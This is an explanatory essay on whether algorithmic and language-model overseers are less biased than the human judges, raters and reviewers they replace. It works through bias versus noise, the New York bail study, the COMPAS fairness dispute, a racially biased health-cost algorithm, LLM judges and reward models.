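# Are machine overseers less biased than the people they replace?

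## The argument for machine overseers and what "less biased" means

A machine overseer is a system that judges people, texts or other models in place of a human judge, rater or reviewer. The earliest were simple formulas that turned a few facts about a patient into a prediction. Courts now consult risk scores at bail hearings, employers sort applications with screening software, and online platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules. Large language models now also judge the output of other language models, during training to steer what a new model learns, and afterwards to measure how good it is.

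The claim that such systems judge better than people goes back to the 1950s, when the psychologist Paul Meehl found that simple statistical models could predict outcomes more accurately than clinicians. A second claim, that machines are also less biased, developed alongside this work on accuracy. Its defenders have applied it first to clinics, then to courtrooms and the training of AI.

### The argument and where people have made it

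In its general form the argument has three premises and a conclusion, which comes last:

1. Human overseers are prejudiced and inconsistent.
2. A machine treats like cases alike.
3. People can measure a machine's bias and correct it.
4. Replacing human overseers with machines therefore reduces bias.

*Want Less-Biased Decisions?* (Miller, 2018), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, makes nearly all of this argument. Miller complained that critics of algorithms rarely ask how the same decisions would turn out without them. The article compares algorithms with people in five settings. In mortgage lending, automated underwriting predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters did and approved more borrowers, especially underserved ones. In job screening, an algorithm at a software company treated candidates without referrals or prestigious degrees more favorably than the firm's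 own screeners did. At bail hearings in New York City, an algorithm could have jailed fewer defendants than the judges did, with no more crime and smaller racial disparities. In child-welfare screening, a tool in Allegheny County was reportedly less biased than human screeners had been. In the choice of company directors, an algorithm was less likely than firms are to choose well-connected men with a finance background. The bail and director results come from algorithms that researchers ran on past records, so they show what a replacement might have done.

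The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, that the algorithm beats judges in bail decisions because "it is less biased, and it is not at all noisy".

People have since applied the same reasoning to language models. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) recommended the model partly because human moderators interpret the same policy differently, but added that a model can carry undesired biases from its training. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, argued for AI feedback, in which a model rather than a human rater supplies the preferences that train another model. They wrote that vague instructions leave annotators to rely on "personal biases". Some of their annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people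 in other countries. A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), credits AI feedback with "significantly reducing human involvement and the associated biases", which assumes that removing people also removes the biases. Model judges are language models that score or compare outputs on instruction. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, objected even to checking these judges against human labels, because the labels contain human bias.

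### How well the premises hold

The evidence that people are inconsistent is strong. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe two financial firms that tested their own staff. About 70 professionals in one firm and 50 in the other put a dollar value on the same few case files, without knowing that the study was about reliability. The researchers compared employees in pairs, dividing the difference between their valuations by the average of the two, so $600 and $1,000 differ by 50%. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%, but the averages were 48% and 60%, and staff with five or more years in the job did no better. People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61.

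Human raters in AI training have the same problem. Developers pay them to compare or score a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers they preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of these ratings don't express a settled preference. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly cancel out in an average, so these shifts suggest that the inconsistent raters were also prejudiced, or at least had a systematic lean.

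A formula necessarily treats like cases alike, and Kahneman and colleagues regard this as its main advantage over experts. Language models can treat like cases differently because they usually pick their words with some randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a model judge agreed with itself in 86% of repeated trials, while different model judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. It cites earlier studies in which people agreed with each other 81% and 66% of the time. Only the 76% is comparable to these human figures, since both measure agreement between different judges, and it gives the models no clear lead.

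Small changes in presentation also affect verdicts. Feng and colleagues showed model judges the same two answers in both orders and counted how often the judge's preference changed. The rate was 25% for one small commercial model and 76% for an older open one. Even the best models they tested in 2025 were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of hard comparisons. People were inconsistent on about a third of complex ones.

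Mullainathan (2019), an economist who has studied discrimination by people and by software, argues in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* that a machine's bias is easier to measure and correct than a person's. He compares two studies. In one, researchers sent employers fictitious résumés under names that sounded black or white. White names drew 50% more callbacks, but the work took months of subterfuge and did not show that any particular firm was at fault. In the other, Mullainathan and colleagues examined a program that health systems used to identify their sickest patients. They could in effect run hundreds of thousands of patients through it and measure how its results differed by race. They also built a prototype that would correct the bias, as did the manufacturer, whereas implicit bias training seems to achieve little.

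Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein likewise hold that algorithms make it "far easier to know whether discrimination has occurred". In both texts, this depends on somebody keeping the program's inputs and training data, and on trained auditors being able to see them. Mullainathan wrote in 2019 that the United States lacked the regulation this would take. The premise therefore doesn't hold for a company that withholds its data from auditors.

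Even if all of this is true, it does not follow that machine overseers are less biased than people. A machine can be consistent and still be biased, and being able to correct its bias does not make that bias smaller than a person's. Finding out which is smaller requires measuring both.

### Bias, noise and group gaps

Bias is systematic error in one direction, measured against a stated standard. Noise is unsystematic variation between judgements that should be the same. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four pounds too low has a serious bias and no noise, while one that gives different readings when the same person steps on it twice is noisy.

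An overseer can be like the first scale, consistent but biased. A program that screens applicants for a desk job and rejects everyone over fifty would always give the same answer for the same application, so its noise would be zero. But if age makes no difference to the work, the program is biased, because it rejects every qualified older applicant and never errs in their favour. A careless manager who rejected half of all applicants at random would treat the older ones better.

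Real model judges show milder forms of this. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, compared three human annotators with three model judges. The models agreed with each other far more than the people did on how comprehensive the legal reasoning was, scoring 0.41 against 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average of the people's, at 0.16 to 0.33. The paper comments that "reliability is not validity". These correlations call for some caution, because the average of three people who barely agree is an unreliable standard. Human raters can also be consistent without being valid. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may pass every test of consistency and still measure something other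 than what the developer wanted.

Noise is also much easier to measure than bias. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to a target with the bull's-eye removed, where anyone can still see that the shots are scattered but not whether they missed to the left. The test suite that Feng and colleagues built measures consistency without human labels. It checks only whether a judge's verdicts stay the same when the order changes and fit into one coherent ranking. A judge that was consistently prejudiced against informal English, for example, could get a perfect score. Across thirteen models, the scores did correlate with two benchmarks of accuracy at about 0.8 to 0.9, so consistency is some evidence of quality. But at least one of those benchmarks relies on human labels, which the suite was meant to avoid.

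A group gap is a difference in outcomes between groups, and it may or may not reflect bias. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, a philosophy paper, gives the example of an eye-screening program. Trained graders catch 90% of patients with a serious diabetic eye disease, while the program catches 97% of those in one ethnic group and 100% of everyone else. The program creates a three-point gap but misses fewer patients in both groups than the graders do. A strict egalitarian would forbid it because of the gap, but someone who gives priority to the worst-off could accept it.

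Finally, a comparison needs a human baseline, which is the bias of the people the machine would replace, measured on the same or a closely matched task. Suppose examiners mark essays by second-language writers 5 points too low out of 100, and show no bias for or against longer essays. A machine that takes over the marking can compare with them in five ways.

| The machine... | What it does in the example |
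|---|---|
| inherits the bias | marks the same writers 5 points too low, having learned from the examiners' marks |
| amplifies it | marks them 8 points too low |
| reduces it | marks them 2 points too low |
| reverses it | marks them 3 points too high |
| adds a bias | gives long essays 4 points too many, which the examiners never did |

One machine can do several of these things at once. It might halve the penalty on second-language writers but start to reward padding. Whether it is less biased overall then depends on how much people decide each error matters. Amplification can also happen later, if a model trained on the machine's marks ends up more biased than the examiners were.

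### One judge or a panel

Bias and noise both add to error, but they respond differently when several judges share the work. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, who compared people and language models at estimating how a group would rate online comments, give a formula for the average of *k* judgements:

error = b² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

The error is the average squared distance between the panel's averaged judgement and the right answer. The letter b is the bias, or how far the judges miss on average. V is the variance, which measures how widely single judgements scatter around their average. γ (gamma) is the correlation between any two judges' errors after removing their common bias. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together.

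Each judgement equals the right answer, plus b, plus a leftover error that averages zero and has variance V. Averaging *k* judgements leaves b unchanged, and squaring b gives b². Squaring the average of the leftover errors produces *k* terms of size V and k(k − 1) cross terms of size γV, all divided by k². This equals V/k + (k − 1)γV/k, or γV + (1 − γ)V/k.

The first term is the bias, and the second is the part of the scatter that the judges share. Adding judges to the panel reduces only the third term, which is the part of the scatter specific to each judge. The formula assumes that all judges on a panel have the same bias, variance and correlation, which will be only roughly true of real panels.

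Some invented numbers show what follows. The judgements lie on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Bias b | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Variance V | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Correlation γ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Error of one judge | 0.0904 | 0.0164 |
| Error of 14 judges | 0.0152 | 0.0155 |
| Error that no panel can get below | 0.0094 | 0.0154 |

The machine's bias is four times that of the human raters, but a single machine still has a much lower error than a single person (0.016 against 0.090) because individual people's ratings vary so widely. That variation averages out as a panel grows. Twelve people are enough to be more accurate than one machine, and a panel of 14 or more is more accurate than any number of copies of the machine. Whether the machine is an improvement therefore depends on whether it replaces a lone rater or a committee of 14.

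The machine's correlation is as high as 0.9 because the example takes bias and variance over many cases. If one copy of a model misreads a case, the other copies will tend to misread it too, and these shared mistakes appear as correlation. Amin and colleagues note that when one model answers the same question repeatedly, the random parts of its answers may be almost unrelated. If the correlation γ were zero, the machine's floor would fall to 0.0064, and a panel of machines would beat an equal panel of people at any size.

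A study that finds less error in one machine than in one person therefore doesn't show that the machine is less biased. Much of the evidence for machine overseers is of this kind, and the gain may come entirely from lower noise. Lower noise is still an improvement wherever one person would otherwise decide alone, but it has a drawback that the formula leaves out. An applicant whom one manager rejects unfairly can try another firm, but if every firm uses the same program, they will all reject the applicant.

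### The choice of standard

The b in the formula is a distance from the right answer, so measuring b requires first deciding what the right answer is. Critics and defenders of overseers variously base the right answer on later outcomes, the law, expert opinion or a group's own view.

The invented example shows how much the comparison can depend on who sets the right answer. The judges estimate how offensive a comment is, and the group it targets puts the right answer at 0.30. People average 0.32 and the machine 0.38. If a panel of experts instead puts the right answer at 0.37, the same judgements are 0.05 too low for people and only 0.01 too high for the machine. One machine then has an error of 0.0101, while no human panel of any size can get below 0.0115.

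Someone often has to choose which outcome to measure, even though outcomes look like the most objective standard. The health program that Mullainathan's team examined was meant to find the sickest patients, and its designers measured sickness by spending on care. American society spends less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, so even a score that predicted spending perfectly would understate what black patients needed. The team estimated that removing the bias would more than double the number of black patients who got extra help. Outcomes can also be missing where they matter. A lender, for example, almost never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

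American law has two standards for discrimination. One forbids intentionally treating people differently because of their race. The other, known as disparate impact, forbids practices that harm a group without justification, regardless of intent. A program that doesn't use race as an input will generally pass the first but can still fail the second. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of standard changes the racial gap measured in 2.2 million street stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped and 57% to 58% of the black and Hispanic ones, a gap of 13 to 14 percentage points. Adjusting for everything the officers recorded reduces the gap to 3 or 4 points, while adjusting only for the estimated chance that the person carried a weapon increases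 it to about 15.

The smaller figure comes from treating entries such as "furtive movements" as good reasons for a frisk, although they correlate with race and are weak predictors of whether someone has a weapon. The 15-point gap is a better measure of whether risk justified the frisks, and it stays large even if the risk estimates are off by half the average rate at which frisks found a weapon.

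The choice of test can change which group appears to be the victim of discrimination. A common test compares how often searches of each group find something, assuming that a lower success rate means officers searched that group on weaker grounds. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) applied this test to police stops in California, and the results pointed to discrimination against white people in a third of the state's large agencies. Their own test also requires that officers search the group with the lower success rate more often. On the same stops, it found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities.

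When experts set the standard, it may change during the comparison. In OpenAI's moderation scheme, policy experts and GPT-4 label the same examples, and the experts then review the disagreements. Some disagreements lead them to clarify the policy, which changes what counts as an error for both the experts and GPT-4.

Amin and colleagues define the right answer as the average of what a group's members say for themselves. By this definition, members who report their own views have no bias, only noise, and a machine can at best equal a large enough crowd of them. The same is true of any benchmark that treats average human opinion as the truth. If the people whose opinions are averaged share a prejudice, a machine without it will be scored as biased.

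The difficulty also affects the data used to train language models. Comparing raters shows how they differ, but if they all like long answers, no one can tell from their labels whether length is a bias or a merit. *BA-DPO* (2026), a method for removing rater bias during training, therefore requires developers to declare in advance which features of an answer count as bias and which as quality. Its ethics statement calls that choice normative and says that the people it affects should have a part in it.

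## Algorithms trained on outcomes, from clinical prediction to bail

The earliest machine overseers were trained on actual outcomes rather than people's opinions. A parole board that frees a prisoner, for example, learns within a few years whether the prisoner went back to jail. Psychologists used such outcomes to compare people's predictions with those of formulas long before machine learning was practical.

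### Formulas against clinicians

For *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl collected about 20 studies in which clinicians and a formula had predicted the same outcomes from the same information, such as whether parolees would stay out of jail. The clinicians formed an impression of each case, while the formula combined a few facts in a fixed way. The clinicians did not predict more accurately in any of the studies, although many of the formulas were far from the best possible. In 1966 Jack Sawyer extended the comparison to clinicians who had information that the formula lacked, such as an interview, and still found no advantage for them. In the preface to a 1996 edition, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies, at most 5% of which favoured the clinician.

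The psychologist Robyn Dawes, with Bernard Corrigan, reported in 1974 that adding up the relevant facts with randomly chosen weights still beat the experts on average, as long as each weight had the right sign. Even a formula modelled on an expert can beat that expert. A researcher builds one by fitting a formula to the expert's past predictions, without looking at how the cases turned out. Dawes called this bootstrapping.

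It works because the formula drops whatever was erratic in the expert's judgement. Write the expert's prediction as J = M + e. M is what the formula gives for the case, and e is everything else that moved the expert, such as tiredness, the previous case or a real insight that the formula lacks. Suppose that e has nothing to do with the actual outcome, y. Then J and M have the same covariance with y, but J varies more. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations (sd), so

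corr(J, y) = corr(M, y) × sd(M)/sd(J)

The last fraction is below 1 whenever e varies. If it is 0.8 and the formula's predictions correlate with outcomes at 0.5, the expert's predictions correlate at only 0.4. The expert can predict better than the formula only if e contains enough insight to outweigh its noise.

Bootstrapping doesn't remove bias, though. If a parole officer always overestimates how dangerous young men are, a formula fitted to the officer's ratings will too. A formula fitted to what parolees later did need not copy the officer's prejudice. But Meehl's studies compared overall accuracy, not whether errors fell more heavily on one group than another, so they provide hardly any evidence about bias.

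### The New York bail study

This older research had two other weaknesses. It often lacked outcomes for the people whom the expert had turned down, and experts may have been aiming at something besides accurate prediction. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to address both in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the bail study that Miller and Sunstein relied on.

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. During the years of the study, New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to come back to court. The decision therefore depended on a prediction that the researchers could check. They had records of 758,027 defendants who came before judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The study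 uses "crime" as shorthand for missing a court date, so its headline crime figures for New York measure missed court dates.

The algorithm is a set of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Kleinberg and colleagues gave it the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. They trained it on released defendants and tested it on defendants left out of the training data. For the riskiest 1%, it predicted a 62.6% chance of a missed court date. Judges released nearly half of these people, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

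That alone doesn't prove the judges wrong, because they might have recognised the risk and still thought jail too harsh. The researchers therefore compared lenient judges with strict ones. Which judge hears a case in New York depends on who is on duty, so within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the stricter judges had differed only in jailing people at a lower level of risk, their extra detainees would all have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did.

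The stricter judges' extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by raising the detention rate 2.8 percentage points instead of 6.6. This is the study's most secure result because it doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. The algorithm only chooses whom to jail from among people the lenient judges released, and the records show whether those people missed court.

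Replacing the judges altogether is harder to simulate, because the algorithm would also release people whom the judges jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that they would have missed court dates at the same rate as released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, and if judges followed the algorithm in every case, the researchers found that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime.

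The assumption could be too generous. If judges jail every young man with a gang tattoo and the records don't mention tattoos, estimates based on the young men they released will understate the risk of the jailed ones. The researchers therefore tried the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges would jail was certain to miss court. The estimated reduction in crime was still about 14% (58% of the main estimate), and the reduction in jailing was about 19% (44% of the main estimate). They also repeated the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large counties, counting rearrests as well as missed court dates. There the algorithm could reduce crime by 18.8% or jailing by 24.5%. In New York, ordinary regression achieved about four-fifths of the gains from machine learning.

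The result on race is weaker than Miller's summary suggests. Black and Hispanic people made up 82% of the defendants and 88.9% of those whom the judges jailed. Under the plain algorithm they would have made up 90.1% of those jailed, a difference from the judges small enough to be chance. Disparities fell only when the researchers added a rule about race. In one version, the algorithm ranked each group separately and stopped jailing black and Hispanic defendants once it had reached the number that the judges had jailed. This kept disparities from rising, with almost no more crime than under the plain algorithm. Stricter versions reduced black and Hispanic people's share of those jailed to their share of all defendants, and still produced less crime than the judges did.

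An algorithm can make disparities easier to reduce, but people have to decide to reduce them. They would also have to consider each defendant's race, which American law restricts.

Each racial group's share of the jail population can't show whether the algorithm or the judges were biased. A better test compares defendants of different races who would have behaved the same way if released. One algorithm was trained on New York City cases without using race, and set to release 73% of defendants. It recommends release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. That difference accounts for 77% of the gap between the two groups in its recommendations. In the same kind of comparison, unequal treatment of equal risks accounts for about two-thirds of the racial gap in the judges' release rates. By this standard both are biased,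 and the algorithm has no clear advantage.

### Why the judges did worse

Judges see things in court that are not in the records, such as how defendants behave and what they are wearing. Economists usually expect this extra information to help. To test whether it did, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions rather than which defendants would miss court. This "predicted judge" is a bootstrapped formula like those Dawes studied. It was not trained on data about who missed court, so it could beat the real judges only if they were misusing what they saw.

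The predicted judge did beat the real judges. The researchers again started from the people released by the most lenient judges, and selected for detention those the predicted judge was most likely to jail. With detention up 6.6 percentage points, the predicted judge reduced missed court dates by 13.4%, against 9.9% for the real judges. Across all the stricter judges, it produced about half the improvement that the risk algorithm did. Models of single judges also outperformed the real ones, so the advantage didn't come only from averaging many judges' opinions.

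The researchers conclude that judges mistake noise for signal. Judges released low-risk defendants consistently. Their decisions were most erratic for the riskiest defendants, some of whom they treated as low-risk. But "noise" here covers anything that the recorded facts can't predict. A judge who was harsher to black defendants than to white ones with the same record would add to this noise, because race was not an input. Some of what the predicted judge removes may therefore be bias, and the test can't measure how much.

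### Arrests, costs and other proxies

An algorithm trained on outcomes cannot be fairer than the record of those outcomes. Missed court dates are a fairly direct measure of what New York judges were supposed to predict. Most risk scores also try to predict new crimes, but courts only have records of arrests.

Suppose 20% of the people awaiting trial in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence. Police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of its offenders, but only a quarter of those in the other, so the recorded rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. An algorithm that predicted rearrest perfectly would then rate people in the heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky, although they are no more likely to commit a crime. Checking its predictions against the records would not reveal the error, because the records miss more of the offences in the other neighbourhood. The New York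 street stops described earlier, in which officers frisked black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than risk justified, show how such records come about.

Training an algorithm on a different outcome can also change the results a great deal. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained theirs on missed court dates, it would also have reduced rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3% at the judges' release rate. When they trained it on those crimes directly, the reduction would have been 57.3%.

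The best-documented failure of this kind is a health program that used spending on care as its measure of sickness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, 2019) describes how the program scored patients by their predicted costs, and health systems automatically considered those in the top 3% for extra care. At that cut-off, black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. If the program had treated equally sick patients equally, the black share of the group considered for extra care would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the bias. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the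 bias by 84%.

This bias in the program came from unequal spending, not from doctors' opinions of patients. Training on outcomes protects against the prejudice of individual experts, but not against prejudice that has already affected the outcomes.

### The COMPAS dispute

Even with a perfect record of outcomes, people can disagree about what it means for a score to be unbiased. The best-known disagreement is about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. COMPAS's mistakes tended to harm black defendants and favour white ones. It rated 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of the white ones. Among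 those who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as low risk.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant much the same risk of reoffending for both groups, a property called calibration. ProPublica's own data largely support this claim. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Both sides' figures were correct, because the groups had different base rates. Overall, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in these data reoffended, and with a difference like this, a calibrated score will normally have different error rates for the two groups.

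In an invented example, a score rates people in two groups as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of those rated high risk and 20% of those rated low risk reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Rated high risk | 750 | 250 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 450 (60% of 750) | 150 (60% of 250) |
| Rated low risk | 250 | 750 |
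| Rated low risk and reoffend | 50 (20% of 250) | 150 (20% of 750) |
| Do not reoffend but rated high risk | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Reoffend but rated low risk | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The score means the same thing in both groups, yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a high rating as one in group B.

The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of those rated high risk who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. The reoffenders it catches are then a fraction p(1 − m) of the group. They make up a share v of everyone rated high, so the harmless people rated high must be a fraction p(1 − m)(1 − v)/v of the group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of the group that is harmless, gives the false alarm rate:

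f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If the same share of the people a risk score flags go on to reoffend in two groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each, it must wrongly flag a larger share of non-reoffenders in the group with the higher reoffending rate. The exceptions are a score that never raises a false alarm and a score that catches no reoffenders. Alexandra Chouldechova published the identity behind this result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

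A developer can make the false alarm rates equal by using a higher cut-off for one group than for the other. But then two people with the same risk can get different treatment because of their group. Choosing between equal false alarm rates and equal treatment for people with the same risk is a matter of values, and more data or a better algorithm will not settle it unless the algorithm becomes perfect.

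The conflict applies to human judges as well as algorithms, though critics sometimes present it as a defect of algorithms, because the derivation doesn't depend on a computer. A judge who jails some defendants and releases others is also sorting them into high and low risk, and the same identity applies to the result. The judge's error rates are harder to find because judges don't write down a risk estimate for each defendant.

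Dressel and Farid tested this on people in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They gave online workers short descriptions of Broward County defendants that left out race, and asked whether each would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the workers wrongly predicted that 37.1% of black defendants and 27.2% of white defendants would. COMPAS wrongly flagged 40.4% and 25.4%. The gap was about 10 percentage points for the workers and 15 for COMPAS, so COMPAS is somewhat worse by ProPublica's standard, but most of the gap was there when people made the predictions. COMPAS wasn't more accurate either, even though, as *Psychological AI* points out, it draws on more than 130 variables and the workers had little or no experience. Online workers are a poor stand-in for judges, however, because judges have more training and more distractions.

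### Judges with risk scores

The simulations assume that judges follow the algorithm's recommendations, but in practice the scores are only advice. Such advice does have some influence on judges. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, which Kleinberg and colleagues re-examined, researchers gave eight of 16 judges guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions matched the guidelines much more often than the other eight judges' did.

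In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied what happens when judges override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They examined 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as prior convictions and recommends either release or detention. The city's 62 judges overrode it in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

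A judge may override the algorithm because they want to release more people than its designers did, so an override isn't necessarily a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how the 80% with the lowest scores would have behaved if released. Some of those people had been jailed, so their behaviour was unknown. But cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone below a given score. They used those judges' defendants to estimate the whole group's behaviour, extrapolating slightly to a release rate of 100%.

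By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges (standard error 14 points) did worse than they would have by picking people to release at random. Under the judges, 15.9% of released defendants missed court or were rearrested. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the city had released everyone.

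The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar records, so they seem to have made better use of facts that it lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. Less skilled judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the skilled group, but experience, party and the judge's own race made no measurable difference.

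The study also compares bias directly, which few studies do. The researchers measured how much more often each judge and the algorithm released white defendants than non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Only about a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and the more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps. This is better evidence for the algorithm than the New York simulation, because a court was actually using the score. But these judges had all seen the algorithm's advice, so the comparison doesn't show how biased they would have been without it.

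Judges elsewhere have ignored much of the advice. Virginia courts use a risk score to identify offenders for alternatives to prison. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the median judge diverted only about 40% of the offenders recommended by the score. The overall diversion rate went from 34% to 33% after the state adopted the score, although following it could have raised the rate by up to a quarter. One reason judges depart from the score is that youth strongly predicts reoffending, but judges have traditionally treated it as grounds for mercy. Sentencing has aims besides preventing crime, so these departures aren't necessarily errors. Racial disparities did not measurably change across the state, but sentences for black defendants rose relative to those for other defendants in the courts that appeared to use the score most.

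Kentucky's bail system shows the effect of a recommendation separately from the effect of the prediction behind it. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, the state has scored defendants by formula since 1976. The version in use around 2011 sorted them into low, moderate and high risk. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation of release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of cases. Judges could already see the risk levels, so the recommendation gave them no new information about a defendant.

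The recommendation still changed judges' decisions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, for which the law made no recommendation. The share of defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from about 30%. Albright later estimated an increase of 30% to 40% for cases near the dividing line. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the law if a released defendant committed a crime.

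The recommendations didn't help all defendants equally. After the change, judges released 46% of white defendants and 36.7% of black defendants without money bail, a gap of 9.3 points. If the courts had followed the recommendations automatically, the figures would have been 94.8% and 91.5%, a gap of 3.3 points. Albright found that black defendants were less likely to be released without money bail than white defendants with identical scores, so different scores can't explain the whole 9.3-point gap.

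The 3.3-point gap makes the algorithm look a little better than it should, because so few defendants would have faced money bail. The automatic rule would have required it for 8.5% of black defendants and 5.2% of white defendants, making black defendants 63% more likely to face it, compared with 17% more likely under the judges. Still, the rule would have spared most defendants of both races from money bail, and the comparison of defendants with identical scores points to unequal treatment by the courts.

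Part of the difference is between judges. Judges whose caseloads had a black share 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation about a quarter less than average, and neither local crime rates nor the judges' own race or experience explained this. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation may protect a judge's reputation less in some counties than in others. If so, a statewide rule that treats all defendants with the same score alike can still widen the racial gap, because judges follow it more where fewer defendants are black.

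## Reward models trained on human preferences

Developers of language models can't look up which of two answers to a medical question was clearer or kinder, the way they could look up whether a released defendant returned to court, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people will choose, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People supervise less of this training than the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" suggests. They compare only tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, while the reward model scores millions of answers that no person sees.

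Training on human feedback therefore already uses a machine overseer, the reward model. Like the bootstrapped formulas that Dawes studied, it reduces the random inconsistency in people's judgments but keeps their consistent tendencies, including biases. It also has a source of bias that those formulas lacked, because developers build it from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Some developers also replace the human raters with a model.

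### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) shows that only the difference between the scores matters:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

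Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. Solving the formula for the gap gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 60% of the time. If the reward model gives the longer answer a probability s of winning, its average penalty per pair is −0.6 ln s − 0.4 ln(1 − s), which is smallest when s is 0.6. The model therefore learns to score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher.

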